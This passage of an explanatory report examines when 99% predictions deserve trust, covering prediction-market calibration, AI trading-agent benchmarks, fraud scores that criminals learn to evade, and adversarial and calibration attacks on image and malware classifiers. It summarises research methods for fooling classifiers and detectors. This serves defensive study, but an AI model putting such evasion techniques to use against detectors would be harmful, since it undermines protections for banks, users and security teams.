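As with the NBA upset, a single failure is little evidence of how often such prices fail, so an analyst needs to look at many contracts, including those that resolved as expected.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) used 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of games in major sports leagues to check calibration at different times before expiry. Prices matched win rates almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them as expiry approached. Near-certain prices are most common near expiry, when the result is becoming clear, so good calibration earlier is little reason to trust them. The sample is also effectively smaller than 23 million, because thousands of trades on one game share a single result, just as plays in one game do in the data behind win-probability models.

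Moshrefi also found that parlays, which pay out only if several predictions all come true, cost more than the prices of their parts implied. The excess grew with the number of parts, even when the parts were well calibrated. A buyer who checks only the single-game prices would miss the excess.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on each day's maximum temperature. Long before the close, unlikely outcomes were overpriced. In the last 1 to 12 hours, favourites were overpriced instead, by a margin nearly ten times as large, so contracts that looked almost safe failed more often than their prices implied. A simple statistical correction to the prices brought no significant improvement. The study covers only one kind of contract, and its result near the close reverses the usual favourite–longshot bias in betting, in which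 longshots are overpriced and favourites underpriced.

Kalshi's political markets seem closer to the usual pattern. In the data behind *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, larger trades in these markets were associated with prices more compressed towards 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that large trades carry the best information, as they do in Easley and O'Hara's model.

Traders have a much stronger motive to correct a 99-cent price that is too high than one that is too low. If the true chance is 95%, a No share that costs 1 cent has an expected value of 5 cents. If the true chance is 99.9%, a buyer ties up 99 cents to earn an expected 0.9 cents, and a small fee or a month's wait can cancel the gain. This is a reason to expect 99-cent prices to be too low rather than too high, though the temperature contracts suggest that traders don't always correct the ones that are too high.

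A single payout rate for all 99-cent contracts would hide these differences. By the rule of three, supporting a 99% rate requires at least 300 unrelated contracts without a failure. Checking each combination of six topics and five periods before expiry would therefore require at least 9,000 contracts at that price alone.

### AI agents as traders

An AI agent trading in these markets faces adverse selection from two sources, because both the agent and the other side choose when to trade.

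*Prediction Arena* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI models trade on both exchanges. The organisers pick the markets on Kalshi, while on Polymarket the models choose their own by searching the whole site by keyword, category, trading volume or time to expiry. Letting the models choose is closer to real trading, but it carries a risk that a fixed list of questions limits. Suppose that 1,000 contracts are all correctly priced at 95 cents, and that an agent's estimates are scattered around the truth, so that it puts 100 of them at 99%. The agent buys those 100 because they look underpriced, and they fail 5% of the time, five times the rate it predicted. This happens even if no opponent does anything, because an agent that trades only where it disagrees with the price selects the contracts it has overestimated.

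*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) instead tested agents on recordings of four past Kalshi episodes, covering cryptocurrency, weather and sport, with realistic fees. The baselines were an agent that traded at random, an agent that ran on GPT-4.1 nano (a small OpenAI model from 2025), and a conventional rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average. Agents that traded without a clear edge could do badly because of fees and losing contracts, while strategies that took fees into account stayed competitive in the more volatile episodes.

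Four episodes and one weak model provide very little evidence about what current models could earn. Also, a recording contains the orders that informed traders placed at the time, but nobody in it can notice the agent's habits and start to exploit them.

### Whether a market's 99% deserves more trust

Market prices already reflect informed trades, and in Glosten and Milgrom's model they need no further discount. After a sale at 94.05 cents, for example, the dealer's estimate is 94.05%. A 99% prediction from a single forecasting model has not been adjusted for informed trading.

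A decision not to bet is informative too. In the worked example, if a potential trader sees the 99% prediction and does not bet against it, the estimated chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.95%. If 100 people in turn decline, it falls to about 0.006%. When a price stays at 99 cents for weeks in a busy market, many people have declined to bet against it. However, the calculation assumes that each of the 100 people independently had a 5% chance of knowing the answer. When only a few people share a secret, other people's decisions not to bet provide almost no information.

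The capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, shows how little a price can move when one of those few people trades. US forces seized Maduro in the early hours of 3 January 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleges in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan the raid, had been buying Yes shares in a contract on Maduro losing power by 31 January.

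| Time (US Eastern) | Alleged purchases | Price of a Yes share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, evening | 14,600 shares | under 13 cents |
| 1 January, evening | 73,700 | under 13 cents |
| 2 January, morning | 90,300 | under 13 cents |
| 2 January, 8:30–10:00 pm | more than 250,000 | under 13 cents |
| 2 January, 10:42 pm | none listed | about 22 cents, briefly |
| 3 January, 4:21 am, capture announced | none listed | 37.5 cents |
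| 3 January, 4:25 am | none listed | 95.5 cents |

Van Dyke allegedly paid about $32,500 for more than 436,000 shares, an average of 7.4 cents each, and made over $404,000. The people on the other side held No at around 93 cents, slightly short of near-certainty. They had several days of heavy buying to learn from, but apart from one brief spike the price stayed low until after 1 am on the day of the raid. Cheap shares in a dramatic event probably attract many buyers who know nothing (the right-hand column of the first table), and an insider's orders are hard to distinguish from theirs.

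Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty and disputes that the trial belongs in New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). The trial was due to open on 7 December 2026. According to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026), the question of whether the contracts are swaps, a type of derivative that the CFTC regulates, is left for the trial.

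Prosecutions like these may keep insiders out of prediction markets, and so may employer checks. According to Sidley, one leading platform announced in June 2026 that it would begin requiring some users to verify their employer before trading in higher-risk markets. If such measures work, forecasters have less reason to worry when someone offers to bet against them, but the market price also reflects less of what insiders know.

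A market's 99% therefore deserves more trust than a single model's if many people could profit by betting against it, and if those who know the answer are free to trade and have had time to do so. If a model puts an event at 99% and the market price is 90 cents, the people selling at that price are offering to bet against the forecast. Before treating the nine-cent gap as profit, the model's user needs some reason to think the forecast is better informed than the sellers are.

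## Payment fraud scores and criminals who learn what gets approved

A criminal with stolen card details can change the payment, whereas a trader who dislikes a price on a prediction market can only decline to bet. The criminal can choose the amount, shop, device and time of day, and learns from each attempt whether that combination gets approved.

When someone pays online, the shop's bank forwards the request to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank uses a model to score the payment based on facts such as its size and how it compares with the cardholder's past spending. Ideally, the score is the probability that the payment is fraudulent. If the score is below a threshold, the payment goes through. If it is above, the bank blocks the payment or asks for further proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode. The bank only finds out later whether the payment was fraudulent, usually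 because the cardholder complains. Researchers call this answer the label.

The threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give a general rule, which they tested on spam filters. For payments, it tells the bank to block when the odds of fraud, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed

(value of approving an honest payment − value of blocking one) / (value of blocking a fraud − value of approving one).

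In their experiments, a correct decision scored 1, a missed spam message scored −1, and filtering out a genuine message scored −10, −100 or −1,000. The filter should therefore block a message only if the probability that it is spam is above 84.6%, 98.1% or 99.8%, respectively. Likewise, a bank that considers refusing an honest customer much worse than missing a fraud will block only on near-certain scores.

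### When frauds move between score bands

Suppose that 1,000 of every million payments (0.1%) are fraudulent and that a bank sorts payments into three bands by score. These numbers are invented, and the fraud rate is higher than the average for European cards. About 0.015% of European card payments, by number, were fraudulent between 2022 and 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

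At first the scores are well calibrated. The safe band is 99.99% legitimate, and 500 of the 505 payments scored "99% fraud" are frauds. Then criminals learn what gets approved and redesign 600 of the frauds, all of which now land in the safe band. Of these, 480 used to land in the top band and 120 in the middle.

| Band | Frauds / payments before | Fraud rate before | Frauds / payments after | Fraud rate after |
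|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90 / 900,000 | 0.01% | 690 / 900,600 | 0.077% |
| Middle | 410 / 99,495 | 0.41% | 290 / 99,375 | 0.29% |
| Top | 500 / 505 | 99% | 20 / 25 | 80% |

The safe band is still 99.92% legitimate. Rounded to one decimal place, that is a fall from only 100.0% to 99.9%, but the number of frauds in the band has risen more than sevenfold. Blocking only the top band used to stop half of all frauds and now stops 2%. The bank's overall accuracy, the share of payments it handles correctly, falls only from 99.95% to 99.90%, because nearly all payments are honest and the bank still approves nearly all of those.

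The top band loses calibration because most of the frauds leave it while the five honest payments stay. The odds that a payment in this band was fraudulent were 100 to 1, but only 4% of the frauds remain, so the odds are now 4 to 1. If only half of the frauds had left, the band would still be 98% fraud. The fraud rate can therefore stay near 99% despite considerable evasion, and a bank that watches only this rate will be slow to notice the problem.

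The bank can see at once that the top band has shrunk from 505 payments to 25, because it can count them without knowing which were frauds. But the band would shrink in much the same way if the criminals had given up, and the bank can tell which has happened only from the labels.

### Labels that arrive late or never

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long compromised cards went unblocked in a working detection system. Only 1% had been blocked an hour after their first fraud, and 30% after a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Meanwhile, more than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day.

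Honest payments take even longer to confirm, because nobody reports that a payment was fine. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes how banks mostly treat a payment as genuine once a fixed period passes without a complaint. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model. Some labels are still wrong after that wait. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, so banks record any fraud that goes unnoticed as an honest payment.

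If complaints about the 690 frauds in the safe band came in as quickly as those card blocks, the bank would know of about 207 after one day and would provisionally count the other 483 as honest. The 207 should still cause alarm, since the bank would normally know of about 27 by then. But this comparison assumes that cardholders notice the new frauds as quickly as the old ones, and frauds that imitate ordinary purchases may well be harder to notice.

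Delayed labels do limited harm on their own. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites experiments by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets with seven levels of delay, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew. But if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or on the label itself, the performance estimate is merely out of date. It becomes biased when the model's decisions determine which labels exist.

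When a bank blocks a payment, no money is taken, so the cardholder has nothing to dispute, and the bank may never learn whether the payment was honest unless it asks. If the bank leaves blocked payments out of its records, then in the example its data from before the criminals adapt will be missing half of all frauds, the half that were easiest to recognise. If it instead counts every blocked payment as a fraud, the top band will appear to be 100% fraud both before and after the criminals adapt, and the bank won't see the fall from 99% to 80%.

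The obvious remedy is to investigate a random sample, either by contacting customers or by letting a few suspicious payments through. This works well in the safe band, where an audit of 10,000 randomly chosen payments would find one fraud on average before the criminals adapt and about eight afterwards. It works badly in the top band because there are too few payments to check. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that 99% of the band's payments are fraudulent takes about 300 payments that all prove fraudulent, and the band has shrunk to only 25 of every million payments. Even if the bank checked every payment in the band, it would have to process twelve million payments to reach 300, and by then the criminals might have changed methods again.

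Some companies try to estimate performance without labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* discusses confidence-based performance estimation, which uses the model's own probabilities in place of the missing labels. For the 900,600 payments in the safe band, each scored at 0.01%, this method would predict about 90 frauds, but there are 690. The method depends on the model still being calibrated, which is what the bank needs to find out, and the paper notes that it typically overestimates performance when the relation between payments and fraud has changed.

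### Fraud detection as a game

Dalvi and colleagues were among the first to analyse this kind of contest as a game. Their spam filter used naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in genuine mail. The filter adds up the weights and labels the message spam if the total is above a threshold.

1. The filter's designer moves first and trains on ordinary mail, as if no opponent existed.
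2. The spammer knows the filter completely, including its weights and threshold. For each message that would be caught, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth.
3. The designer, who knows the spammer's costs and method, builds a new filter against the altered messages.

The third move relies on working backwards. For any message *x*′ that arrives, the designer lists every original message *x* that the spammer would have turned into *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

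P(*x*′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(*x* | spam) over all *x* that the spammer would change into *x*′.

A message that a few reassuring words keep just below the spam threshold now looks suspicious, because a spammer would add only enough of them to get through. A payment just small enough to avoid a block looks suspicious for the same reason.

One of their test collections contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 genuine ones. With the lowest of the three penalties for losing genuine mail, the original filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once spammers could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. The new filter blocked no genuine messages, whereas the original had blocked two. In a harder version, where spammers replaced words with synonyms, the original filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

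The recovery from 481 to 93 is a best case, because the designer knew exactly what the spammer would do. Real opponents know less about each other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and they study how an attacker could learn enough to evade it. A card thief sees only approvals, refusals and requests for a passcode, not the score.

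*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, gives the first mover more foresight. An institution publishes a rule *f*, knowing that people will respond to it. A person with features *x* can change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′), and picks the *x*′ that maximizes *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′). The institution knows these costs and the make-up of the population, so it can choose the rule that classifies the most people correctly after they respond. This is a Stackelberg game, the economists' term for a contest in which one side commits first and the other responds.

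The two games also differ in who adapts. Dalvi and colleagues let only spammers alter their messages, whereas Hardt's game lets anyone adjust, so it suits lending better than card theft. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from earlier work in which bank customers change their payment patterns to improve their predicted credit risk. These customers need not be dishonest, but the patterns the bank learned from old records no longer indicate the same credit risk.

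Suppose a bank blocks purchases above £200 at shops new to the cardholder, and thieves will give up as much as £80 of a purchase to get it approved. Thieves who planned to spend between £201 and £280 will then spend £200 instead. If the bank expects this and sets the limit at £120, thieves who wanted to spend more than £200 will no longer be willing to cut their purchases enough to get them approved. But the bank will also block honest customers who spend between £120 and £200, most of whom don't know that the limit exists. Whether the lower limit is worthwhile depends on how many of these customers there are and how accurately the bank has guessed the £80.

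### Whether criminals respond to the scores

Official fraud figures are consistent with a good deal of adaptation by criminals, but they don't include the scores banks gave individual payments, so they can't show whether frauds moved between score bands.

In Europe, card fraud came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. EU law generally requires customers to prove their identity in two independent ways, which is called strong customer authentication, but it allows exemptions. A payment company with a low fraud rate may skip the check for a remote payment of up to €500 if it rates the payment as low-risk in its own risk analysis. That limit is in the published rules, so criminals can learn it without probing.

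Remote card payments that companies exempted as low-risk had fraud rates of 0.08% to 0.11% by value in each half-year from 2022 to 2024, around three times the rate for cards as a whole. The EBA and ECB write that high fraud rates among exempted payments "could suggest" that fraudsters target commonly used exemptions. In a 2025 press release, the EBA stated more firmly that new types of fraud often target these exemptions.

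The evidence better supports the cautious wording. The 0.033% average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Skipping a security check would also let more fraud succeed even if criminals chose their targets at random. And the fraud rate for these low-risk exemptions fell from 0.11% in late 2022 to 0.08% in late 2024, although it should have risen if criminals were getting better at exploiting them. Better risk analysis may have outweighed their efforts, but we can't tell from the published totals.

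British figures give clearer signs that criminals respond to security measures. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the banking trade body UK Finance, counts 3.78 million cases of card fraud in 2025, up 11% in a year, while losses hardly changed at £594.9 million. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance says that criminals get round one-time passcodes by tricking customers into revealing them, but that the extra obstacles have reduced the average loss. A thief trying to keep a fraud score low would also make smaller purchases, so the trend fits adaptation to the scores too, but it doesn't favour that explanation over UK Finance's.

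The trend may have turned since. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that cases of unauthorised fraud, nearly all of which involve cards, fell by 17% to 1.64 million in the first half of 2026, while losses fell by only 2% to £343.5 million. The average loss per case therefore rose by about 18%, to roughly £209. Banks prevented a further £810.5 million, about 70% of the attempted total by value, the same proportion as in 2025.

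Fraud in which criminals persuade the account holder to make the payment grew much faster over the same period, with losses up 22% to £316 million and cases up 25% to 138,345. These payments are hard to score because the real customer makes them and can pass every identity check. UK Finance adds that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Better card security probably pushed some criminals into this kind of fraud, but 58% of these cases began on online platforms, and growth in online selling and advertising could have produced many of them anyway.

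Other increases in fraud don't depend on criminals adapting. UK Finance recorded 21% more mobile banking fraud in 2025 and notes that the rise is in line with growth in the number of users. It also expects more cases of lost and stolen cards because more cards are in circulation.

A bank with good labels could tell whether criminals or honest customers had changed their behavior. In the band example, the criminals moved and the honest customers did not. If unusual Christmas gift purchases instead raised the number of honest payments in the top band from 5 to 50 while all 500 frauds stayed there, the band would fall from 99% to 91% fraud, but the safe band would remain 99.99% legitimate. The evidence that criminals had adapted would be stronger if frauds gathered just below a limit soon after a bank changed it, with no such shift at banks that left their limits alone.

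Dalvi and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind for spam. To imitate ordinary change, they trained their filters on one collection of email and tested them on another with different subject matter. The filters did only marginally worse than when trained and tested on the same collection, whereas a deliberate opponent had completely defeated the original filter. This was a single test on two small collections, but it shows that a model can handle ordinary change well and still fail completely against an opponent.

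### What retraining can and cannot fix

The usual response to either kind of change is to retrain the model on recent payments, but the most recent labels are few and unrepresentative. Investigators can check only a small number of alerts each day, and those are the payments the current model scored highest. Labels for other payments come later.

Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked on this problem in the 2010s, using a stream of more than 75 million card transactions from three years. They trained one model on investigators' recent feedback and another on the older delayed labels, then combined the scores, because in a single pool the many old cases would outweigh the few recent ones. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* appears to follow their method in its account of the problem. The method makes better use of the labels a bank has, but it can't supply missing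 ones.

The delay in getting labels also limits how far a bank can trust its scores. Suppose most labels take ten days to arrive and criminals change their methods every thirty days. Even if the bank retrains its model as soon as the labels arrive, the model will be outdated a third of the time. If criminals change their methods every ten days, it will always be outdated.

Faster retraining does not necessarily end the contest either. Dalvi and colleagues ran their game for many rounds, retraining the filter each time, and it never settled. Spammers added words that the filter associated with genuine mail. Retraining removed that association, so the spammers dropped the words. The next filter, trained on spam without those words, associated them with genuine mail again, and the spammers brought them back. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. A bank that discards old fraud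 patterns as soon as they disappear risks the same cycle.

Kehrenberg and colleagues set out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. A model is stable if it is the best possible model for the data that appear once a bank deploys it, so that retraining returns the same model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach such a model if the measure of error is well behaved and people's responses change smoothly as the model changes. There is little reason to expect fraudsters to respond smoothly, since a slight change in a threshold can make a whole method of theft stop working and send everyone who used it elsewhere.

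Even a stable model may be a poor one. It has the lowest error on the data that results when criminals respond to it, but a different model might make fewer errors on the data that results when they respond to that model instead. A bank that only retrains never looks for such a model. To find it, the bank would have to know or estimate how criminals would respond to models it has not yet used.

Large payment processors usually test a new fraud model by running it alongside the live one for a while, recording its scores without acting on them. This shows how the new model handles current payments, including frauds that criminals have shaped to get past the live model. But criminals can't adapt to the new model until its scores affect which payments are approved. So even if its 99% scores prove correct throughout the trial, that doesn't show they will stay correct once criminals adapt.

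## Confident errors that attackers find in image and malware classifiers

Unlike a card thief, who usually learns only whether a payment went through, someone attacking an image or malware classifier can often see its stated confidence or practise privately on a similar model. They can then try hundreds of variations on one picture or file and submit only the one that works.

### How a classifier arrives at 99%

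A neural network that sorts images into categories first computes a score for each category. A function called softmax then turns the scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …).

With two categories, only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 4.6 gives the higher-scoring category 99%, and a gap of 6.9 gives it 99.9%. The formula doesn't measure whether the input resembles anything in the training data, so a network trained on cats and dogs divides 100% between them even if the picture shows a bus.

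Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these networks are usually near-certain about very unfamiliar inputs. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides its possible inputs into regions and is linear within each. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where every class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two scores almost always keeps growing. A gap of 2 (88% confidence) becomes about 6 (99.8%) at three times the distance. At ten times the distance it is about 20, and the stated chance of error is two in a billion.

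Pixel values have an upper limit, so nobody can move an image arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues found a way to train image networks to give low confidence on inputs far from that data, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category that provably outscores the real ones on very distant inputs. Many malware detectors use decision trees, whose scores can level off at 99% outside the range of the training data.

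Attackers seldom need strange inputs to fool a classifier. Around 2014, researchers found that they could change an image classifier's answer by altering the picture so slightly that a person would see no difference. To find such an adversarial example, an attacker nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the score of a wrong category, keeps each change within a small limit, and repeats. The altered picture is still close to ordinary ones, so making the network less sure about inputs far from them does not solve this problem.

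Classifiers under attack can be very confident in their mistakes. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested AI-image detectors that were nearly perfect on unaltered images. Under attack, the detectors mistook AI-generated images for real ones and were systematically overconfident in those errors.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also leave the predicted label alone and change only the probability. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four versions:

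- An underconfidence attack brings the top category's probability as close as possible to the runner-up's.
- An overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 100%.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack picks a probability by chance for each picture and steers the model towards it.

The attacks targeted two common kinds of image network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, on everyday photographs (CIFAR-100), pictures of objects (Caltech-101) and German traffic signs. The attacker could only submit pictures and read the output. The table gives the ResNet's expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

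| Pictures | Accuracy | Before attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2% | 54.0% | 12.4% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 3.5% | 36.1% | 2.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 2.9% | 41.9% | 39.9% |

The overconfidence attack seriously harms anyone who relies on near-certain predictions, though it looks almost harmless when measured by expected calibration error, which it even reduced on Caltech-101. On traffic signs it raised the average confidence from 98.0% to 99.8%, which implies that 0.2% of the answers were wrong. The actual figure was 2.8%, 14 times as many. On CIFAR-100 the average rose to 99.6%, and the true error rate was about 30 times the implied 0.4%. Expected calibration error measures gaps in percentage points, so a change from 98% to 99.8% barely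 affects it.

The maximum miscalibration attack could in theory do much worse than the table shows. Suppose a classifier has *K* categories and is right a fraction *q* of the time. A perfect attack would give every wrong answer a confidence of 100%, a gap of 1. It would push every correct answer down to 1/*K*, the lowest confidence that a top category can have, for a gap of 1 − 1/*K*. The calibration error would be

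(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − 1/*K*) = 1 − *q*/*K*,

or 99.1% on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues limited the number of attempts, so they fell well short of this. But consider an operator who acts only on predictions of 99% or more, which is normally a sensible precaution. Under the perfect attack, this operator would act on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, while accuracy stayed at 88.1%.

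These figures apply when the attacker alters every picture in the test, but most real attackers control only what they submit. The maximum miscalibration attack also requires the attacker to know which answers are wrong. Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 pictures that the ResNet classified with about 90% confidence, it took an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount.

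Attacking a classifier's confidence can do harm even if its answer stays correct. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that uses a model's stated probabilities to price loans. If the model is overconfident, the lender suffers unexpected defaults, and if it is underconfident, the lender charges too much and loses customers. An attacker could also spoil the calibration so that the lender's own monitoring forces it to take the model offline. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the method from images to models that classify points in a network, where the attacker changes the links between the points.

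### Why recalibration cannot repair the damage

If forecasts of 99% come true only 95% of the time, the usual remedy is to report 95% instead. Temperature scaling, a common version of this, divides all the scores by one number, chosen from past results, before applying softmax. Recalibration works if predictions with the same score are about equally likely to be correct, a condition that an attacker can deliberately break.

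| Inputs | Scored 99% | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Attacked | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Together | 11,000 | 9,950 | 90.5% |

A correction based only on the score has to give ordinary and attacked inputs the same probability. The best it can do is 90.5%, which is more than 8 points too low for ordinary inputs and about 85 points too high for attacked ones. A reliability table for the combined inputs would still show perfect calibration.

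Even the combined figure holds only for that mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, and the attacker controls the mixture. With 5,000 attacked inputs instead of 1,000, the share of correct predictions would be 67.7%. If the attacker stopped, it would return to 99%.

Obadinma and colleagues found much the same. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's calibration error from 5.2% to 3.4% before any attack. After a maximum miscalibration attack, the error was 64.3%, slightly higher than without the correction. With their own method, compression scaling, it was 21.8%. Compression scaling raises low probabilities, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually both right and confident. That helps when an attacker has lowered the confidence in correct answers, but it can't help with wrong answers that are already near 100%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from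 attacked pictures, left a calibration error of 43.1% and reduced accuracy to 79.0%.

Better calibration can also help the attacker. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, studied classifiers that choose the label with the lowest expected penalty, much like the bank's blocking rule for payments. They treated 100 of 1,000 image categories as sensitive. They set the penalty at 200 for mistaking a sensitive picture for an ordinary one and at 5 for the opposite mistake. With only two categories, a classifier using these penalties would choose "ordinary" only when its probability was above 97.6%.

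On unaltered pictures, this rule reduced the average cost from 6.47 to 2.38. An attack aimed directly at the expected cost raised it to 3.50, still far below the 13.94 for a classifier that chose the most likely label. Calibrating the probabilities improved the defence but also improved the attacks, because the attacker used the same probabilities to find the changes that raised the cost most.

To do better than 90.5%, the operator needs something besides the score to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones. Suppose a detector flags 900 of the 1,000 attacked inputs and 100 of the 10,000 ordinary ones, regardless of whether the classifier is right. The classifier is right on 9,806 of the 10,000 unflagged inputs, or 98.1%. This is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still almost twice the 1% that a 99% score implies.

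### What certified calibration guarantees

Emde and colleagues tried to put a limit on the harm that any attack of a given size can do, including attacks nobody has invented yet. They start with a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture (100,000 in their tests), classifies each one, and combines the results. A small change to the picture can't alter the combined result much. They can therefore calculate, for each picture, a radius within which the label cannot change, and a lower limit *l* and upper limit *u* on the confidence.

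The worst case for the Brier score follows directly. The attacker lowers the confidence in every correct prediction to *l* and raises it in every wrong one to *u*, so for *N* predictions

worst Brier score = (1/*N*) × [sum of (1 − *l*)² over right answers + sum of *u*² over wrong answers].

Suppose a classifier assigns 99% confidence to its label for each of 100 pictures, and 97 of the labels are right. Its Brier score is 0.0295. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 90% and 99.9%, the score rises to at most 0.0396.

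Expected calibration error is harder to bound, because changing a probability can move it to another row of the reliability table. Emde and colleagues searched numerically for the arrangement of probabilities that gives the largest error. The search may miss the true maximum, so its result is only an approximation. They ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using networks whose certified accuracy was close to the best at each radius.

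| Radius of change | Pictures certified as correct | Worst calibration error found, usual adversarial training | After training against calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which each run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.00, an attacker can change every value in one of these pictures by about 2% of its range, but can't turn a single black pixel white, which is a change of 1.73.

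Other kinds of attack can easily exceed these limits. When Emde and colleagues let an attacker change each value in a larger photograph by at most 2 steps out of 255, a standard network's calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, changes that small can add up to a radius of 3.04, just above the largest radius they certified.

The bound covers only pictures whose label the method can certify at the chosen radius, and it doesn't cover new kinds of picture. It limits an average over many predictions, so it barely constrains the 99% row. The best result in the table is a calibration error of up to 10 percentage points, which is far too large to support a claimed failure rate of 1%.

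### Malware detectors and later software

Limits on the size of an attacker's changes are even less useful for malware than for images. A criminal can rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its job, and the new version doesn't have to look like the original. Detectors become outdated as both malware and harmless software change. *TESSERACT* (2018) showed that many published results for Android malware detectors were inflated because the tests ignored the order in which apps appeared. Researchers now commonly train a detector on older software and test it on newer software.

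*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a study of about a million Android apps, trained malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. For one widely used type of detector, the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 97.5% on apps from the training years to 59.5% for 2016–17 and 47.2% for 2018–25. The share of malware this detector missed rose from under 2% to 64%, while false alarms became slightly rarer.

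If one app in ten is malicious, at those error rates a "harmless" verdict was right 99.8% of the time at first and 93.3% later. The decline was uneven, with better results in 2019–22 than in 2018.

The pattern resembles the fraud example, in which criminals changed their behaviour and honest customers didn't. It is consistent with deliberate evasion, and *DRMD* (2025) describes malware authors imitating harmless apps to avoid detection. But an old detector would struggle to recognise entirely new kinds of malware even if their authors had never thought about detectors.

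Other studies have found large declines over shorter periods. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, cite an Android detector whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. *Moirae* (2026) reports that an older detector's accuracy fell from 92.5% on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps. A new system that monitors apps as they run stayed about 87–92% accurate, but by 2021 it missed nearly a quarter of the malware, partly because some malicious apps did nothing suspicious while monitored.

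*EMBER2024* (2025) gives some idea of how much of the problem comes from age alone. On files that appeared 1 to 12 weeks after its training data, its detector gave a randomly chosen malicious file a lower score than a randomly chosen harmless one only 0.3% of the time. The figure was 4.6%, about 15 times as high, for a set of malicious files that had at first got past every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of them. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) puts the number of files in this set at 6,315.

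Malware from new families was also harder to detect than usual, but much easier to detect than the files that had evaded antivirus products. The writers of some of those files probably tested them against such products before releasing them, while others may have been lucky. A classifier's good record on recent files is therefore little evidence of how well it will detect the ones that get past other defences.

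### Whether the confidence gives a warning

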